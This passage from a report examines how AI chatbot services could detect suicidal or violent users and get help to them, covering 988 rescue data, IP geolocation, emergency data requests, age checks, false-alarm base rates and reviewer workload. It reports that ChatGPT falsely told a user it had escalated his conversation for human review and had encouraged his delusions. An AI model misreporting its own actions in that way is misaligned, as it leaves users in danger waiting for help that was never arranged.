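Much less is known about what happens after active rescue. The review by Hoffberg's team includes one large set of measured outcomes, from the public ambulance service in Andalusia, Spain. Of 20,942 calls between 2007 and 2013, 72.4% ended with the crew taking the person to an emergency department, and crews resolved another 13.1% on the spot. About 2% of people refused help. In 516 cases (2.5%), the person died before the crew could take them to hospital. These people or those around them had contacted an ambulance service rather than an anonymous line. The figures also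 do not separate voluntary from involuntary hospital stays or show how patients fared afterwards.

Studies can follow up very few people rescued through a crisis line. In another study of 1,617 callers to US hotlines included in the review, counsellors started three rescues, and interviewers later spoke to two of the three people.

A rescue may begin with a police welfare check, a visit by officers to see whether someone is safe. The share of 988 dispatches that involve police is unclear. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* pointed out in 2024 that Drapeau's data did not separate police from paramedics. A federal plan from April 2024 called on states to report how many contacts led to a law enforcement dispatch.

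*Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the possible results when police respond to people in a mental health crisis. The list draws on research about emergency calls in general, so it shows that these harms occur but not how often they follow a call to 988. In its September 2024 statement, 988 Lifeline itself referred to the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response for suicide prevention".

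Mad in America describes a woman who called 988 while walking late at night. She had suicidal feelings but says she was not about to act on them, and she wanted to stay anonymous. She did not know that a counsellor could ask 911 to trace her call. Her account shows that the policy can surprise callers, though not how many.

The evidence on whether people would call again is indirect. Drapeau cites an April 2023 survey of 5,052 US adults in which 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police and 40% that they would have to go to hospital against their will. Most people in such a survey have never called 988 or had it send responders to them. Gould's 2025 interviews could have covered what rescued callers would do next time, but the study excluded those callers from the start.

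Counting the lives that rescue saves is just as hard, because some of the people rescued would have survived anyway. Counsellors also send help to the callers they think are in most danger, so comparing rescued callers with the rest would make rescue look less effective than it is.

### What carries over to a chatbot

The results from telephone lines come from conversations with trained people, and the ASIST trial suggests that the training makes a difference. A chatbot can use some of the same methods, such as asking directly about suicide and exploring reasons for living. But the trial compared counsellors with other counsellors, so it doesn't show how well those methods work when software uses them. Callers have also chosen to contact a crisis line, while someone like Dana, who opens a general-purpose chatbot at night, may not be looking for that kind of help.

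Text-based crisis lines are closer to chatbots than phone lines are, though humans write the replies. Their results are mixed. About two-thirds of suicidal people who used 988's chat service before its relaunch said it had helped, compared with 97.7% in the telephone interviews. For Crisis Text Line, a US text service, the figure was nearly 90%, but that included people who were not suicidal. The text and chat services used automated surveys rather than interviews, which Gould and colleagues warn may explain some of the difference. In a Dutch study of 526 crisis chats, 20.2% of users felt better by the end and 33.1% did not seem to. People can evidently get help through text, but a chatbot company should not assume that its success rates will match those of a phone line.

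A text chatbot also cannot hear the user's voice. Hunt, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, surveyed 137 Australian crisis workers, who linked suicide risk to patterns of low or changing mood, hopelessness and anger that differed somewhat between male and female callers. The survey did not test whether these judgements were correct. Crisis workers often guess a caller's gender from their voice. Without the voice, a chatbot has less information about distress but also one less possible source of bias.

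The rate at which 988 sends help is a poor guide to how often an AI company should. A counsellor has usually questioned the caller, tried to calm the situation and asked for agreement before sending anyone. An automated flag on a message involves none of those steps, so acting on it directly would probably produce more false alarms. Responders fail to find some callers even though 988 usually has a phone number to pass on, and they would probably fail more often if a company had only an email address.

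Like anonymous helplines, AI services have trouble finding out what happens to users after a crisis, but accounts can help. If a user comes back under the same account, the company can see that they are alive and may learn how they are, which a phone line that keeps no numbers cannot do. If the user never comes back, the company cannot tell whether they recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

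The risks of a police visit also apply when an AI company calls the police, because the same officers may respond. A 988 counsellor can stay on the line until they arrive and tell the caller what to expect, but a company that alerts the police after reading a chat may have nobody talking to the user.

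## What an AI service knows about who and where a user is

An ambulance crew needs a street address, and often a flat or room number. AI companies hold a lot of data about their users, but most of it is more useful for identifying someone than for finding them quickly.

### What the account and the conversation contain

OpenAI collects a name, contact details and a date of birth from people who create an account, and payment information from those who pay, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). An email address alone does not show where to send an ambulance, and anyone can create one under an invented name. A university or work email address is more useful because the organisation probably has the person's home address. A company may not connect everything one person has written, because people can open a second account with another email address. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada,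 did this after OpenAI banned the first account.

A phone number is more useful, because a company could pass it to 911 operators, as 988's counsellors do. But a prepaid number may have no reliable name or address attached.

Payment records often contain the most reliable name a service has for a user, because a bank has usually checked it. An ambulance could go to the billing address, but the user may not be there, because students pay with a parent's card and people move or travel. Someone who subscribes through an app store may have given their name and address only to the store, and free users may not have given them to anyone.

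The best location data comes from the user's device. Some of OpenAI's services let users share a precise position, for example from GPS, which is usually accurate to within several metres outdoors. In a block of flats, this would get an emergency crew to the building but not to the right floor. Sharing is optional, and many users will have left it off.

A linked family account can help without location data, because the parent OpenAI alerts may be in the next room. OpenAI also uploads the address books of users who choose to connect them, so it could in principle search them for a relative. But users share their contacts to see who else uses the service, and the people listed have not agreed to be involved in an emergency.

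Dana's messages may be more precise than any of this, but nobody has checked them. A hotel and room number could be part of a short story, and Dana may have moved since mentioning a home street in March.

### How far an IP address gets responders

Even a user who never logs in sends the company an IP address, which commercial databases can match to a place. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of these databases on 37,302 connections with known locations in 175 countries. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The mobile connections came mostly from schools in developing countries, where the databases are less accurate in general, so the mobile figures may overstate the error for a phone in Europe or the United States.

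All four databases named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. That is accurate enough for choosing a national helpline, but not for sending an ambulance. MaxMind, which supplies one of the databases, warns in *Geolocation accuracy* that its data is never precise enough to locate a household or a street address. MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide* gives the share of addresses that its main city database places within 50 km of the right spot: 62% in the United States and 70% in the United Kingdom. Even when the database succeeds by that standard, the area to search is large:

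π × 50² ≈ 7,900 square kilometres

MaxMind also gives a radius with each estimate to show how far off it may be. Nabi and colleagues found that, with the free version of its database, 51% of the true positions lay outside that radius. In a tenth of cases, the error was at least ten times the stated radius. A dispatcher who searched only within the radius would often look in the wrong place.

An internet provider can locate a user much better than a database can, because it can check which customer was using an IP address at a given time. For a home broadband line, that customer's record normally includes the line's street address. However, IPv4, the standard system of IP addresses, has too few addresses, so many providers assign the same one to hundreds or thousands of customers.

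Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, used the logs of a company that delivers web content worldwide to measure how common it is for many users to share an address. One household's traffic varies erratically from hour to hour, while the combined traffic of many users rises and falls smoothly each day. They looked for addresses with the smooth pattern, which generally appears once at least 50 to 100 subscribers share an address. Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses had this pattern, but they produced 41% of IPv4 traffic. Their share of IPv4 traffic was 32% in North America, 29% in Europe, and more than half in Asia and Africa. Under IPv6, the newer system with far more addresses, such addresses produced 5.6% of traffic.

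To identify one customer among many sharing an IP address, an internet provider usually needs the exact time of the connection and its port number, which distinguishes connections from the same address. OpenAI lists the IP address, date and time among the data it logs, but not the port.

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so the chatbot company sees only that server's IP address. If a user in Ohio connects through a server in Frankfurt, the chatbot may offer a German helpline. VPN companies may know who their users are, but some keep no record of who connected when.

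### How the access route changes what a company knows

A company can use this data in a crisis only if it can also read the conversation. With some ways of using a model, one company has the conversation and another has the user's identity.

| Route | What the model's provider can read | What it knows about the user | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, signed in | The conversation | Account details and connection data | A linked parent or chosen contact |
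| ChatGPT, logged out | The conversation | Connection and device data | Nobody, unless the user tells someone |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | The conversation, with a copy for up to 30 days | Account details and connection data | A linked parent or chosen contact |
| Another company's app | The conversation, usually in logs kept for up to 30 days | At most a code for each user | The app's maker |
| An app with zero data retention | Nothing that staff can see | At most a code for each user | The app's maker |
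| Encrypted chat | Nothing | Whatever registration requires | Nobody, unless the user tells someone |
| Open-weight model at home | Nothing | Nothing | People near the user |

Logged-out use is the closest ChatGPT comes to anonymous use. It is available in supported countries, though some people must log in because of their location or network, according to the help article *The ChatGPT home page*. Logged-out users can have only one conversation at a time and cannot save it. OpenAI still receives their IP address and may set cookies, small files that let it recognise a browser on a later visit.

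A temporary chat in ChatGPT hides a user's words from someone who picks up the user's phone more than it hides them from OpenAI. The chat stays out of the user's history, and OpenAI does not train models on it. But according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In rare, high-risk situations, its safety features may also draw on earlier conversations, even if the user has turned memory off.

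Suppose instead that Dana is using a companion app that another company has built on OpenAI's models. That company has Dana's email address and perhaps a payment record. By default, OpenAI keeps the messages the app sends it for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but it may not know which ones are Dana's. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that app makers send a code with each user's messages. The code is computed from the username or email address without revealing either, and it lets OpenAI tell which messages come from the same user.

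To get help to Dana, OpenAI would have to alert the app's maker and rely on somebody there to act at two in the morning. OpenAI can already notify makers when it blocks a user's code, but it describes such blocks only for suspicious biological or chemical activity. The app's maker could also monitor conversations itself, without waiting for OpenAI.

OpenAI approves some business customers for zero data retention, which means that it does not keep their users' prompts or the model's replies. Automated systems still check for misuse. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff learn only the type of activity flagged and cannot read the content, with exceptions such as images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Outside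 these exceptions, the customer has to investigate, and it may be the only party with both the text and the user's name.

In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, an encrypted service on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta promised in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody, including Meta, can read the conversations. The model runs in a sealed part of the server's hardware that Meta says it cannot see into. Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, uses similar hardware, according to heise online's *Confer*. WhatsApp accounts require a phone number, so Meta may know who is chatting but be unable to find out that they are in danger.

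The model can still respond inside an encrypted chat. According to MacRumors (2026), WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the AI has safety guardrails and will refuse harmful requests. Such a model could give Dana a helpline number, but it could not pass the conversation to a human reviewer without breaking the promise that nobody else can read it.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If Dana runs one on a laptop, it works without an internet connection and its developer receives none of the messages. No company can therefore review the conversation, alert a relative or trace Dana. The developer's safety training may still affect the replies, unless someone has altered the model.

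### From a flagged message to a street address

Suppose Dana uses a phone on a mobile network to write to an AI service about dying tonight. Dana is signed in to a free account with an email address and an invented surname, and does not mention being in a hotel. Suppose also that the company alerts emergency services in such cases, although OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police.

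The company's automated system flags the message and queues the conversation for a reviewer, who judges the danger and looks for any mention of the user's location. Finding none, the reviewer collects the user's name, email address, and IP address with its timestamp.

The company now has to work out whom to call. If an employee dials 911 from San Francisco, the call goes to that city's emergency centre, which may be thousands of kilometres from Dana. The IP address may help the company choose another centre, but MaxMind estimates that it places US addresses in the right state only about 80% of the time. Police in Beijing similarly lost time deciding which area's officers should look for a hotline caller.

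Once a police force accepts the case, it asks the mobile carrier who was using the IP address. If many customers were sharing the address and the AI company did not record the port number, the carrier may be unable to tell. The police can then turn to Dana's email provider, which may have a recovery phone number for the account. Each company must be satisfied that the request is genuine and urgent before it releases data, and may need to find someone on duty who can decide.

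With a phone number, the carrier can estimate where the phone is now, but the estimate may cover several buildings. The carrier's billing address for Dana does not help because Dana is not at home. Officers have to try the hotel, where the receptionist looks up Dana in the register under a name the police may not have known an hour earlier. The ambulance crew has no room number until the receptionist finds that name.

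The chain would have been much shorter on a home broadband line, because the provider could have matched the IP address to a household. Neither the carrier nor the email provider would have had to act if Dana had typed the name of the hotel.

### When the authorities ask for data

Someone outside the company can also report an emergency. If Dana sends a friend a goodbye message and the friend calls the police, officers may ask an AI company for Dana's data. OpenAI usually requires a warrant before it gives police the contents of chats, but it makes an exception if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury.

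OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) sets out what an officer must supply in an emergency:

- the officer's name and contact details
- the circumstances and the nature of the emergency
- the reason there is no time for the normal legal process
- the records the officer wants, and the period they cover
- an explanation of how those records would avert the harm

OpenAI then decides case by case. It normally tells users before giving their data to a government, but may withhold notice if telling them could be dangerous.

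OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from authorities between January and June 2026, about one a week, but not how many led to disclosure. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for July to December 2025 lists ten emergency requests, and the company disclosed data in one case. In the same months of 2024, it received one emergency request and granted it. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 shows no emergency requests.

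OpenAI does not say why it disclosed nothing in nine of the ten emergency cases. It may have doubted that there was an emergency, or it may not have had the data. It disclosed chat contents far more often, in 62 of 75 cases, when authorities used a search warrant or similar legal process, which can compel a company to hand over data. An emergency request leaves the decision to the company. Ten requests are too few to show how OpenAI usually decides.

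These figures exclude the referrals OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative over threats to other people. The category containing the 28 requests covers danger to anyone's life, including threats, and a single request may concern several people, so 28 is not a count of suicidal users.

### Age checks and adult anonymity

A company that wants to treat teenagers differently has to sort all its users by age. OpenAI starts by predicting the ages of ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI and its help article *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software uses how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, the general topics they discuss and any age they have given. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on extra protections, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

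An adult whom the software has misclassified as a minor can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and passes OpenAI only the person's date of birth or estimated age.

OpenAI acknowledges that its age predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version, but these don't establish how often the mistake happens. Even if the software misjudged only 1% of adults, a million of every 100 million adult users would have to choose between staying in the teenage version and giving Persona a selfie or a document. OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as a teenager, but it would then miss more teenagers.

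Adults lose some privacy even if the software gets their age right, because it analyses their habits. Users who object can stop the predictions by verifying their age, if verification is available for their account, but they then have to show their face or a document to a second company. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI's description of its age checks as a "privacy compromise for adults", which the company considers worthwhile.

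Privacy advocates can object that this burden falls hardest on the people with the most reason to stay unnamed, such as someone hiding from a violent partner or a gay adult in a country that punishes homosexuality. For them, a promise to delete the document within a week may not be enough, since a thief or a government could obtain it first. Some may stop using the service or move to a model that nobody monitors.

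A person can prove their age without revealing who they are. An organisation that already knows them, such as a government office or a bank, issues a signed digital credential to their phone. When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the phone uses cryptography to show that a trusted issuer has confirmed the person is over 18, without sending a name or date of birth. In a well-designed system, two services cannot compare these proofs to find out that they share a user, and the issuer does not learn where the person uses the credential. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona offers only part of this protection, because Persona sees the person's face or identity document and OpenAI may receive their full date of birth.

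Anonymous proofs of age address much of the privacy objection to age checks, because a service can confirm that someone is an adult without collecting their identity. But a teenager can borrow an adult's unlocked phone, and people without official documents may be unable to get a credential. Users also depend on the issuer to keep its records safe.

They would not help anyone find Dana, since the company would learn only that Dana is over 18. Current age checks would do little more to help an ambulance find a user. A date of birth does not show where someone lives, and the identity document that might show an address stays with Persona, for a week at most. Even if the software correctly identifies a user as a teenager, OpenAI cannot alert a parent unless the family has linked its accounts.

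## How services detect danger and how often they are wrong

An AI company has to notice that something is wrong before it can use what it knows about a user. About 1.2 billion people write to OpenAI's products each week, too many for staff to read everything, so software flags some messages and people check some of those. Both the software and the reviewers make mistakes. Very few users are about to attack anyone, so most alarms about violence would be false even if the system were accurate.

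### How OpenAI reviews a conversation

OpenAI automatically screens users' prompts, the model's replies and uploaded files, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Its tools include classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories such as self-harm or violence. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the company acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which can weigh a longer passage, as well as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Blocklists and hash-matching recognise only what someone has already listed, so they would probably miss a sentence that Dana has just written.

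The software can handle much of what it catches without human review. It may warn the user, stop the model from answering or prevent the user from sharing the chat. OpenAI said in a 2024 filing under EU law that another automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings.

When OpenAI's software flags an account or conversation, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, give it a lower priority, ban the user or pass it on. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

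In describing its review process, OpenAI does not mention reviewers talking to users. A 988 counsellor who is unsure what a caller means can ask, but a reviewer has to decide from the text.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it sent conversations about plans to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts. For self-harm conversations, it has since introduced human review before it alerts a linked parent or a trusted contact.

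Google and Character.AI, a role-play chatbot company, gave much less detail about safety to The Observer, whose investigation the Pulitzer Center republished as *AI Psychosis* (2026). Google said it develops its safeguards in consultation with mental health professionals, and Character.AI said it had invested "tremendous effort and resources in safety". Neither company said in its statement what triggers a review or who carries it out.

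People at some companies read chats to improve the models, so human review does not necessarily mean that someone is watching for a crisis. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's contractors have reviewed conversations with its chatbots for this purpose, and leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) show people doing the same with ChatGPT prompts.

OpenAI also discloses less about some kinds of danger than others. In October 2025, it estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Observer found that the company had not disclosed how it detects these signs, and that members of its wellbeing council did not know how it had reached the figure. Without knowing the method, outsiders cannot estimate how many of those people the software misjudged.

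### Why a conversation is weak evidence

People use chatbots to try out "ideas, personas, fantasies and confessions" (UnHerd, 2026). Someone who types "I'm going to make him pay for what he did" may be writing a screenplay, joking, thinking about a lawsuit or planning an assault. A historian and an attacker may ask similar questions about past violence. The rest of the conversation often makes the user's intent clear, but a user who wants to hide a plan can call it fiction.

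Software can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real crisis as fiction. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five chatbots on conversations in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. According to the Pulitzer Center article, xAI's Grok 4.1 often treated disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether the user was acting. A detector that takes every message literally will avoid this mistake, but it will also flag novelists.

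Some signs of danger appear only across many messages. A user might complain about losing their job on Monday, ask on Wednesday when offices usually close and write a farewell letter on Friday. Each message has an innocent explanation, but together they might worry a reviewer. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns in long conversations. In Nicholls's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely as the conversation grew more disturbing, apparently because the extra context helped them recognise a crisis. But the tests measured the models' replies, so they do not show how often a monitoring system would have raised an alarm.

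Even a correct assessment can go out of date. People can move towards a suicidal crisis and back within one conversation, so when a reviewer opens Dana's chat an hour later, the crisis may have passed, or Dana may have become worse and stopped typing. A user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing, so OpenAI does not require all three before it acts.

### What a reviewer loses when the user is anonymous

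A reviewer who receives Dana's message from a logged-out session can see only that conversation. If Dana had an account, earlier chats might show that Dana has written crime fiction every evening for a year, has talked about dying many times without acting, or has never mentioned it before tonight. The reviewer would read the same message differently in each case, although a long history of suicidal talk does not mean that someone is safe.

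The reviewer also has little idea how old Dana is. OpenAI's age prediction uses an account's history, and a brief logged-out chat provides much less information unless Dana mentions school or a birthday.

Dana's risk also depends on whether she has the means to carry out a plan. A 988 counsellor asks about this when assessing capability. A reviewer knows only what Dana has chosen to say, and a single chat is less likely to include this information than months of conversation. The chatbot can ask her, but if it doesn't, the reviewer can't ask later.

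The reviewer also cannot check with anyone else. A sister might know that Dana is asleep in the next room, or that Dana left the house in distress an hour ago, so even a mistaken alert to her could resolve the case quickly. When the user is anonymous, the company may never find out whether its judgement was right, so it also has fewer known outcomes for measuring and improving its detector.

Most of these losses occur because the user has no account, rather than because the service doesn't know their name. A pseudonymous account would restore the history and perhaps a trusted contact. A service can therefore recognise danger better without learning who its users are, though it may still be unable to send them help.

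### Why most alarms about violence would be false

Suppose that 100 of 1.2 billion weekly users are about to attack someone. Nobody knows the true number, and the error rates below are also assumptions. An automated detector catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then confirm 90% of the attackers it flagged and clear 99% of the people it flagged wrongly.

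| Stage | About to attack | Not about to attack | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 100 | About 1.2 billion | 0.000008% |
| After the detector | 99 | About 1,200,000 | 0.008% |
| After human review | About 89 | About 12,000 | 0.7% |

The last figure comes from:

89 ÷ (89 + 12,000) ≈ 0.007

After two stages that both sound accurate, more than 99 of every 100 remaining cases are false alarms. This happens because the base rate, meaning how common the danger is among all users before anyone looks at their messages, is very low. The 0.1% error rate applies to more than a billion harmless people, while the 99% success rate applies to only 100 attackers.

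The assumption that reviewers would clear 99% of false alarms may be generous, because the harmless conversations that a good classifier flags tend to be the ones that look most like threats. But there could be more attackers. With 1,000 instead of 100, about 7% of the final cases would be real.

The process would still be useful, because a user in the final group is roughly 88,000 times as likely to be an attacker as a user picked at random. That could justify having a specialist look more closely, which would do the user little harm if the suspicion is wrong. It would be much harder to justify sending police to the homes of 12,000 harmless people every week.

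A company can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it will miss more attackers. Suppose a stricter detector flags only one harmless user in 100,000 and catches half of the attackers. After the same reviewers check the flagged users, about 45 true cases and 120 false ones remain, so 27% of the remaining cases are real. But the company misses 55 attackers instead of 11.

OpenAI's actual practice seems closer to the strict end. It made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, compared with about 12,000 cases a week in the first example. Its tools may be better than the invented ones, or it may refer only the clearest cases. The number of referrals does not show how many attackers OpenAI missed.

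### Suicidal distress is common, but attempts are hard to predict

If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion users show possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector with the error rates assumed earlier would correctly flag about 1.78 million of them and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other users. About 60% of its alarms would be correct before human review, compared with fewer than one in 12,000 for violence.

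These alarms identify people who are talking about suicide, but not which of them are about to attempt it. In US government figures, 5.2% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in a year, while about 14 in every 100,000 people died by suicide in 2022. Serious thoughts were more than 300 times as common as deaths. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different age groups and many people survive an attempt.

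Even among people at high risk, few attempt suicide on any particular day. In the Chinese hotline study, 16.8% of the high-risk young callers whom researchers reached had carried out a suicidal act within a year. If those acts were spread evenly over the year, about one caller in 2,200 would carry one out each day. In reality the risk varies, and it is probably greater around the time of a crisis.

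If one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million users would attempt suicide on a given day, that would be 1,800 people. If reviewers recognised 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other users, they would flag 1,440 people correctly and about 90,000 wrongly. Only 1.6% of the people they judged to be in immediate danger would have made an attempt that day.

Knowing more about a user, including their identity, would do little to help a company predict whether they will attempt suicide on a given night. Franklin and colleagues concluded in 2017 that predictions of suicidal thoughts and behaviors based only on known risk factors did little better than chance. Clinicians who know a patient's name, age and diagnosis face the same difficulty. But there is much less to predict when a user says directly that an attempt has begun.

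The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Someone who is thinking about suicide but would not have acted that day may still welcome a helpline number, so a service can offer one on weak evidence. Sending an ambulance to the same person could frighten them or put them off seeking help again.

### How models' judgements compare with clinicians'

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model could grade chatbots' handling of suicide risk as clinicians do. The researchers work at Spring Health, a mental health company, and were validating a test the company had developed. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI models playing ten invented users, who varied in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how open they were about it. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation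 on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed possible risk and whether it asked about it.

The three clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, or about three-quarters. The model's agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was slightly higher, at 0.81. A majority rating smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match, so the higher score does not make the model a better judge than a clinician.

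The study supports using models to check large numbers of chatbot replies against written rules. It does not show that a model can predict who will attempt suicide, because the users were simulated and had no later behaviour to compare with the ratings. The clinicians also gave mixed ratings of how realistic the users were and how well the conversations conveyed the intended level of risk. Flaws in the simulation may partly explain this, but risk may also be hard to convey in text.

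The scoring rules treat a missed sign of suicide risk as potentially very harmful and a false alarm as a minor fault. That weighting makes sense for a chatbot deciding whether to ask a gentle question, but not for a company deciding whether to send an ambulance.

Earlier studies asked models to judge risk more directly, with mixed results. Elyoseph and Levkovich found that a March 2023 version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt in written case descriptions. In their later comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as professionals and GPT-3.5 did much worse. Lauderdale and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error in GPT-4o, which recommended hospital for every veteran in their invented cases, regardless of severity. McBain and colleagues (2025) tested 9,000 responses from three chatbots, which broadly matched clinicians' views at the lowest and highest levels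 of risk but did not distinguish the levels in between.

AI companies have replaced all of those models, and the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shows how quickly results can change. If newer models are still weak at middle levels of risk, that would matter a great deal, because most of the hard decisions fall there. Reviewers need little help judging a recipe request or an explicit goodbye.

### How much reviewers can read, and how quickly

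The number of reviewers limits how fast human review can be. If each of the 1.2 million false alarms about violence in the example took five minutes to check, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. The roughly 3 million alarms about suicidal distress would need about 6,200 more people. A company with fewer reviewers has to raise its threshold, let software clear most cases or leave some unread.

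OpenAI has far fewer reviewers than that, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, which describes a "tiny group" assigned to read millions of messages and unable to keep up. One reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI aims to finish its human review for trusted contacts in under an hour, SecurityBrief Asia reported. That might be soon enough for Dana, who wrote at two in the morning about dying before it gets light, but it would be too slow for someone who had already begun an attempt. An average review time would also not show the delays that matter most, since a team that usually takes twenty minutes may take much longer on a busy night.

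Adding reviewers does not help if flagged messages never reach them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. But a lawsuit described in Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* alleges that OpenAI's system was already scoring messages and flagged 377 of a teenager's for self-harm content. The suit also alleges that the company did not intervene. OpenAI has said that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. If the Khaleej Times report and the lawsuit are both accurate, OpenAI could detect self-harm content but had no procedure for acting on flagged messages.

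Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, found a similar gap in a conversation in which ChatGPT had encouraged a man's delusions for nearly a month. He analysed more than a million words of it with the man's permission. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When the man tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review as a high-severity incident. This was false, but Adler told Fortune (2025) that the claim was convincing enough to make him doubt his own knowledge of the system. A user in danger who believes such a claim may wait for help when none has been arranged.

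Users can also report harmful content, but they may hear nothing back. In September 2025, researchers using a 13-year-old's account sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful replies about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. They received one answer in two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone at OpenAI may have read the other 19 without answering, but a user could not have known.

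More recent findings suggest that OpenAI's safeguards still miss cases. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that protections in the teenage version did not work as promised when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a failure in the alerts to parents. An alert can fail because the software never flags the conversation, a reviewer dismisses it, or the message arrives too late. Parents can't tell these failures apart, and adding reviewers would fix only the delay.

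## How anonymity and the prospect of being reported change what people say

Software and reviewers can assess only what users write. If people write less once they know a company may call for help, a reporting policy could leave the company with fewer conversations to act on. Dana may open up to a chatbot because Dana has not given a name, because no person seems to be listening, or because nothing seems likely to happen afterwards. These reasons usually occur together, but a few experiments have tested them separately.

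### Being unidentified and being unobserved

In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) tested how being identifiable, by itself, affects what people report. They gave a questionnaire to 611 UK military personnel serving in Iraq. Alternate copies asked for a name, date of birth, service number and address, while the others asked for nothing that could identify the person. The researchers promised everyone that they would not show the answers to commanders or refer anyone for care.

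Among those who answered anonymously, 4.8% scored as having probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names. The odds were about three times as high, but only 20 people reached that score, so the true ratio could be between 1.1 and 8.6. For more common mental disorders, the rates were 22.9% for anonymous respondents and 18.1% for named ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers were puzzled by the difference between PTSD and the other disorders, and suggested that soldiers may see PTSD as a clearer sign of weakness. If so, anonymity does the most to help people disclose the things they are most ashamed of.

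*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes an experiment that kept anonymity the same but varied whether people thought someone was watching. The researchers recruited 239 adults to talk to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about topics such as sleep. They told some participants that software ran the interviewer, and others that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them and was choosing the interviewer's replies. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity.

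Participants who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged and tried less hard to make a good impression. The second effect was modest, at 0.37 standard deviations. The paper reports 0.75 for fear of judgement, but its averages and test results imply about 0.4. Whether a person was really operating the interviewer made no difference to either measure. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

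The experiment has two weaknesses. The analysis left out more than a third of the participants, many because they did not believe what the researchers had told them about the interviewer. The experiment also measured how people felt rather than how much they revealed. According to Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, a journal article from the same project did measure disclosure, and found that participants revealed more personal details when they thought the interviewer was automatic.

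Telling users that staff may read flagged conversations could make even people who never log in less open with a chatbot. A company that doesn't disclose this review keeps that openness by letting users falsely believe that staff never read their conversations.

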